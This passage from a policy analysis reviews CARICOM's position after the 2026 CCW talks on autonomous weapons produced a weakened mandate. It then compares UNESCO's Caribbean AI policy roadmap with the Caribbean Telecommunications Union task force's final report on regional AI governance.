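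Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, made the main proposal. He suggested fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. CCW protocols are legally binding, and members last adopted one in 2003. A clear majority backed the plan early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold openly favours a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark text that is not agreed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to define. Overnight it was reduced to a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding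 elements".

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

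The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) calls this a "softened agreement". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, and Løvold says American diplomats spent the week cutting down the draft alongside the Russians.

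The outcome is formally slightly better than the plain defeat Løvold describes, because the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument itself by a set date. But the members must still agree by consensus on what it contains and on whether it is binding. Russia and the United States have both said they prefer voluntary guidelines, and either can now hold out for them until 2028.

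For the CARICOM states outside the CCW, this means about two more years of watching other governments draft. If the result is a protocol, they will have to join the convention before they can join the protocol. If it is a set of guidelines, they will not get the treaty they asked for, though the guidelines might be of some use. Wallace said in his 2023 speech that non-binding agreements had been "of tremendous assistance" against the illegal arms trade in the region.

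### Should the negotiations move?

Løvold concludes that states that want rules on these weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Other weapons treaties have been made this way, and CARICOM supported several of them. Governments went outside the UN to write the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. When a conference working by consensus failed to agree on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. An Assembly conference produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. Wallace said that CARICOM had played a leading role in that treaty, and that paralysis in the older nuclear talks showed why the world needed it.

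Critics usually object that a treaty made without the main military powers will not restrain them. Russia's delegate made a version of this argument in 2023, pointing out that the states developing the weapons take part in the CCW. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and CARICOM has already faced the same problem with the Arms Trade Treaty.

The UN General Assembly record of that 2023 meeting, where several governments explained why they had not joined the landmine treaty, contains some evidence on the other side. India's delegate said that his country had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines. South Korea's said that his had maintained a ban on exports since 1997, the year the treaty opened for signature. Neither country is bound by the treaty, but it may still have influenced them. This evidence is only suggestive, because Egypt, which is also outside the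 treaty, says it stopped producing and exporting mines in the 1980s, long before the treaty existed. Armies may also find autonomous weapons much harder to give up than mines, which are old and cheap and have substitutes.

Another weakness of the objection is that a CCW protocol, like any treaty, would bind only the states that accepted it, so the CCW could not force rules on the great powers. It does offer a chance that Russia and the United States will help write the rules and then follow them. If they did, even modest rules might protect more people than a ban that both countries ignored. That chance looks small after the November conference, but those who want to stay in the CCW can reasonably argue that the new mandate deserves its two years and that a rival process would give both countries an excuse to abandon it.

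Moving talks on autonomous weapons from the CCW to the General Assembly would deprive CCW members of their veto. Most CARICOM states have no CCW seat and so no veto to lose, and all fourteen have missions in New York. The case for an Assembly process is therefore stronger for them than for a state like Argentina, which has its own proposal for a CCW protocol. Staffing the talks would be difficult, however, because treaty negotiations take weeks of expert attention and CARICOM states already struggle to fill their seats for a morning of votes.

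The resolution now before the plenary asks the CCW to begin negotiations. States drafted it before the Review Conference, and the CCW has just declined to begin them. Moving the talks to New York would require a different resolution that convened negotiations under the Assembly's own rules. Its sponsors would first have to find out how many of the 163 governments that voted yes in October would support it.

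## What have UNESCO and the Caribbean Telecommunications Union proposed for AI policy?

The main proposals for civilian AI policy in the Caribbean are UNESCO's roadmap for the region and the final report of the CTU's AI task force. Both are advisory. CARICOM's governments have had plenty of forums on civilian AI but have settled much less than they have on autonomous weapons, where they agree on what they want and lack a forum that will negotiate it.

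### UNESCO's roadmap

Both sets of proposals build on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It gives governments and companies non-binding guidance on assessing the ethical effects of an AI system at every stage of its life. According to *An A.I. Policy Roadmap for the Caribbean* (Simmons and Hector, 2024), UNESCO's Kingston office and the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica had begun research for a Caribbean policy in 2020. The first version of the roadmap dates from September 2021, two months before the Recommendation was adopted, so it could only have drawn on drafts of the Recommendation.

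UNESCO revised the roadmap in 2024. *Artificial intelligence readiness in the Caribbean* (Alexander, Døhl Diouf and Wooding, 2024), a study for ECLAC, the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, attributes the revision to governments' growing interest in digital technology and the public's new awareness of AI tools. In a regional survey by UNESCO, 98 per cent of respondents wanted more public education about AI, and 79 per cent thought AI could bring the region significant opportunities. Some 91 per cent did not know of any regional AI rules or policies, of which there were almost none.

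The survey is weak evidence of what Caribbean people think. UNESCO's presentations give percentages without the number of respondents, and people who fill in a survey on AI policy probably already care about the subject. The CTU's task force later wrote that more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed to the roadmap, but that figure may include people who came to meetings and did not take the survey. UNESCO planned town halls for government, industry, civil society and young people in September 2024, and held three more online in April and May 2025. According to the facilitator's account on the website Conversational Leadership, each session began with an expert interview, and participants then split into groups of four or five to discuss AI's risks and opportunities where they lived.

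UNESCO's *Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap* has four pillars: Culture and Creativity, Governance and Transformation, Upskilling and Education, and Resiliency and Sustainability. Under governance, UNESCO calls for rules that reduce AI's risks. The culture pillar is the most distinctive because it would have governments protect the region's heritage while helping people profit from AI's creative uses. Under education, UNESCO recommends training for marginalised groups and support for people who lose their work to AI, partly to deter crime.

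Simmons and Hector listed seven starting points, including a Caribbean AI strategy, an ethical and regulatory framework, better protection of personal data and a readiness assessment. These are sensible headings, but agreeing to them would not require a minister to change anything immediately.

The most practical of the UNESCO and CTU proposals is UNESCO's readiness assessment, which judges whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to govern AI. Jamaica and Antigua and Barbuda have completed theirs, and Trinidad and Tobago began one in 2025, the year it created a ministry with responsibility for AI, according to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026). The report's table shows no assessment for the other twelve CARICOM members, although its text includes Suriname among the states that have begun or finished one. An assessment is only a first step towards a policy,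 and Antigua and Barbuda still had no national AI strategy in early 2026.

### The CTU's task force

The CTU formed an earlier AI task force in November 2023, which Alexander and colleagues say concentrated on gathering information and raising awareness. It launched the current one in July 2025. The chair was Craig Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies who had sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Early expectations were high, and Guyana Times' *Caribbean AI Task Force launched to guide ethical, inclusive AI development* included model legislation among the task force's planned outputs.

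Ministers of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) gave the group its formal one-year mandate only in October 2025, by a resolution at their 31st conference, going by the date in the CTU's *CTU Caribbean AI Task Force Issues Interim Report* (2025). Ramlal counts 36 members in *Final report on AI harmonization*, with nominees from seven countries. The members included a deputy secretary-general of CARICOM, telecoms regulators, academics and a vice-president of IBM, but all served in their own capacity and could not commit any government.

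The Caribbean AI Task Force made its first proposals in its *Interim Report*, published in December 2025. It called for model laws covering risk and liability, a registry of approved AI systems, a regional computing centre, and a shared unit to check that companies complied. It also promised ministers a detailed action plan with timelines and responsibilities.

The CTU launched the final report on 23 July 2026 at the first Caribbean AI Forum, in St Augustine, Trinidad. The report is more cautious, and its recommendations no longer include the model laws or the registry. It has seven pillars, each with several recommendations. The members explain that they left out costs and budgets because those decisions belong to the institutions that would have to deliver the work. This is a fair reason, but they also left the order of the steps to others, although their closing pages still describe the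 document as containing "a strategic roadmap for policy implementation".

| Pillar | One of its recommendations |
|---|---|
| Data, infrastructure and computing | Study whether states could share computing capacity spread over several sites |
| Governance, ethics and standards | Set regional minimum standards for transparency, risk classification and public purchasing |
| Economy and industry | Make AI cheaper and simpler for small firms to adopt before investing in frontier research |
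| Talent and skills | Retrain the workers most exposed to AI, for example to check quality or supervise AI systems |
| Public sector | Try AI on routine administration before using it for benefits decisions or policing |
| Disasters and climate | Ask CDEMA, the regional disaster agency, to assess a shared early-warning system |
| Global voice | Agree one CARICOM position for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

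Retraining matters most to Jamaica, where about 60,000 people work in call centres and other outsourced services. Much of their work is routine, and generative AI could take it over. The early-warning system has the clearest precedent in a project to improve forecasts and warnings across the Pacific islands, which have a combined population of about 2.3 million. That project cost roughly US$4.8 million between 2021 and 2024.

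### Shared computers, standards and staff

The task force wants enough computing power in the Caribbean for local uses such as flood forecasting, so that governments and universities depend less on foreign providers. It doesn't want the region to train frontier models, which it considers neither feasible nor necessary. In the interim report, it proposed a regional data centre with high-performance computers. In the final version, it asks regional institutions to explore smaller, linked sites in several states. A forecaster in Dominica could then send a job to any site with spare capacity, and the other sites would keep running if a hurricane knocked one out.

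The sites would have to exchange data quickly, but much of the internet traffic between islands currently travels outside the region. The task force cites a finding that 75 to 85 per cent of Latin American and Caribbean traffic passed through Miami. That study dates from 2013, which the task force mentions only in a footnote.

ECLAC's *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025) points out that data centres also need a steady supply of electricity and water, while the region imports fossil fuels at great cost and many of its countries are short of water. Several small sites would need several teams of technicians, so one large centre might be cheaper to run. The task force asserts that small states consistently save money by spreading their machines out, but gives no example alongside the claim. A feasibility study seems the right thing to ask for.

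Common standards would probably achieve more for less money. Risk classification means sorting AI systems by the harm they could do, so that a chatbot answering questions about tax forms faces light rules and software that decides who gets welfare payments faces strict ones. If only Grenada insists on seeing how the welfare software was tested, the vendor may decide that so small a customer isn't worth the trouble, but it would find the same demand from fifteen governments harder to ignore.

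Governments can usually set conditions in their own contracts without passing a new law, so they could adopt a common purchasing standard without the delay that national legislation adds to most CARICOM decisions. The task force wants vendors to accept basic transparency and auditing, and it wants developers to test systems on Caribbean languages and dialects before any ministry uses them. Speech and language models work measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles than on the dialects they were trained on. The task force leaves CARICOM to decide what the minimum standards would contain and which systems would count as high-risk.

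A table in the final report includes the members' suggestion that shared bodies could "pool regulatory talent" and assess risks that no state has the resources to assess alone, but this is not one of the report's numbered recommendations. The closest recommendation is for governments to choose or strengthen an existing regional body for oversight and coordination. The interim report had gone further by proposing a shared compliance and enforcement unit, and had suggested placing the oversight work within CROSQ, CARICOM's standards organisation.

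A regional team could test the welfare program once and send its findings to every government considering it, and each government would still make its own decision. Giving the team power to demand a company's records or impose a fine would be much harder, because each country would have to grant that power in its own law. The team would also need funding for salaries high enough to keep specialists from emigrating. Testing is therefore the sensible place to begin, but unfortunately the task force did not recommend it outright.

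### High intent, low capacity

The Caribbean AI Task Force describes the region as stuck in a "high-intent but low-capacity equilibrium", in which governments announce more than they can carry out, and calls this "a disaster".

Eleven of the fifteen CARICOM members have passed a data protection or privacy law, but only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica have one in force with a commissioner or office to supervise it. Trinidad and Tobago passed its act in 2011 but has brought only parts of it into effect and has no working regulator. St Vincent and the Grenadines passed a privacy act in 2003 and never brought it into force. Suriname has a draft, and Dominica, Haiti and Montserrat have no law of their own. An AI rule that relied on a working data regulator would therefore fail in most of the Community as soon as it took effect.

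Alexander and colleagues also assessed readiness, using a 2023 index by the consultancy Oxford Insights that scored governments out of 100. By the task force's calculation, the sixteen Caribbean countries in the index averaged about 51 for data and infrastructure, 33 for government and 28 for the technology sector. All of them scored zero for vision except the Dominican Republic, which is not in CARICOM. By early 2026 no CARICOM member had adopted a standalone national AI strategy. ECLAC knew of only five Caribbean start-ups with a business model built on AI.

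The rankings may be unreliable. For five of the Caribbean countries, Oxford Insights had to estimate more than 40 per cent of the 2023 data. Barbados fell from 102nd in the world in 2023 to 162nd in 2025, but its government probably did not become that much less capable in two years. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 93rd between 2024 and 2025, which fits its recent work on AI policy but may partly reflect the weight the index gives to published documents.

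The zero for vision is similarly limited, since it records only that a government has no AI strategy. The task force treats the missing strategies as the cause of many of the other weaknesses. It seems at least as likely that the missing strategies and the idle data regulators both result from small administrations having too few people. If so, fifteen new strategies would improve the scores without increasing capacity.

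### How the two documents compare

A UN agency and its consultants wrote the roadmap, while the CTU's report comes from a largely Caribbean task force with a mandate from the region's ministers. This gives the task force a better claim to speak for the region, though Ramlal's slides show only that CARICOM's ICT ministers recognised its work as important for harmonised policy. CARICOM's *Five Insights on Artificial Intelligence AI in Education* cites the roadmap's pillar on education, which suggests that officials read the roadmap but not that governments adopted it.

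The two documents overlap heavily and deliberately. The task force tells CARICOM to build its framework on UNESCO's Recommendation and to carry out more of UNESCO's readiness assessments. Both documents cover skills, data and disaster resilience. UNESCO gives culture more weight, while the task force says much more about computing, finance, trade and representation abroad. The task force also usually names the institution that should act, such as CDEMA for disasters or the University of the West Indies for training.

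Neither document has legal force. The task force's document has no budget or deadlines, and UNESCO's published summaries of the roadmap give none either. This is normal for an adviser such as UNESCO but more disappointing from the task force, whose members blame the region's failures on commitments that had no cost estimates, no one responsible for them and no monitoring.

### Is CARICOM the only bloc without an AI instrument?

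Ramlal's case for urgency relies on a table that compares CARICOM with ten other groups of states. All ten have some collective text on AI, and the entry for CARICOM is "None". But only the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty are binding. The African Union has a strategy, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a voluntary guide, and the Arab League's charter and the Organization of American States' declaration are statements of principle. The OECD, G7 and G20 have voluntary principles or processes and are not regional blocs.

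The final report at one point calls CARICOM the only comparable bloc without a "binding, collective AI governance instrument". The report's own table contradicts this, and Ramlal's slides are more accurate because they omit the word "binding". Even without that word, "only" is a strong claim to base on such a selective table. The table omits the Pacific Islands Forum, which would be the most useful comparison and which the task force recommends working with as a comparable group of small states.

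CARICOM's own entry is also debatable. The Port of Spain Declaration is a collective text on one use of AI, and it is politically no weaker than a charter of principles. CARICOM's ICT ministers also agreed on some kind of AI framework in June 2026, a month before the final report came out. But CARICOM has no published text on civilian AI that all its members endorse. Most of the other blocs have set a standard low enough that CARICOM could meet it at one summit, though doing so would not by itself give any member a working regulator.

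Four CARICOM members, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines and Suriname, joined the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, in which twenty Latin American and Caribbean states agreed to examine what new AI laws they needed. Cuba and the Dominican Republic also signed, so the task force counts six Caribbean signatories. Guyana and Suriname signed the Cartagena Declaration of August 2024, on AI education and governance, along with Cuba, Curaçao and the Dominican Republic. Ten CARICOM members have signed neither declaration.

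### One set of rules or fifteen?

Ramlal told the July forum that no Caribbean country has the market, specialists or money to correct its course alone, and that the "minimum viable scale" is regional, according to The UWI (2026). The argument is strongest for work that every government would otherwise repeat, such as defining high-risk AI or testing a product. Regional rules are also easier to agree on while no country has its own law to repeal, and ECLAC found in August 2025 that no Caribbean state had passed an AI law.

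In 2024 an ECLAC study by Alexander and colleagues advised governments to adopt national laws on AI's use and risks, and to cooperate so that those laws would be compatible. A year later ECLAC thought it "might be too early" for AI-specific laws. It recommended training legislators and regulators first, and working on data protection, cybersecurity and automated decisions in the meantime. The later advice looks better, given that St Vincent passed its privacy act before anyone was ready to administer it.

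Separate national policies have some merits. Jamaica can move now and the others can learn from its mistakes, whereas a shared law would be delayed until the slowest of fifteen parliaments passed it. Countries also have different needs. Jamaica has an outsourcing industry to protect, and Haiti has no data protection law. The task force accepts this and rejects a uniform model.

Some harmonisation is happening anyway because Caribbean governments are drawing on European law. Barbados and Jamaica modelled their data laws on Europe's, including a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and Antigua and Barbuda has considered an approach like the EU's AI Act. That act already applies in Guadeloupe and Martinique and reaches some companies outside the EU. The task force warns against "copy-paste governance", meaning rules that assume large, well-staffed regulators. The warning is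 a good one, but governments will probably still copy European rules if they have no Caribbean model to follow.

On balance, the evidence favours agreeing regionally now on definitions, purchasing conditions and shared testing, while each country gets its data protection law working. A common AI statute can wait until there are people to enforce it.

### The forum and after

The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported the July launch under the headline *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future*, which makes an advisory report sound like an agreement between governments. Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) had asked the two-day forum for commitments that were "time-bound, fundable and measurable". Neither the university's account nor the CTU's *Caribbean Charts a United Course for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced any such commitment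 or mentioned a government that had adopted the recommendations or offered to pay for them.

The task force's members write that their interim report helped shape both an AI programme that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and CARICOM plan to run from 2026 to 2030 and ECLAC's work on national AI agendas for small islands. The UNDP-CARICOM programme might pay for one or more of the seven recommendations, which neither UNESCO's roadmap nor the task force's report could do alone.
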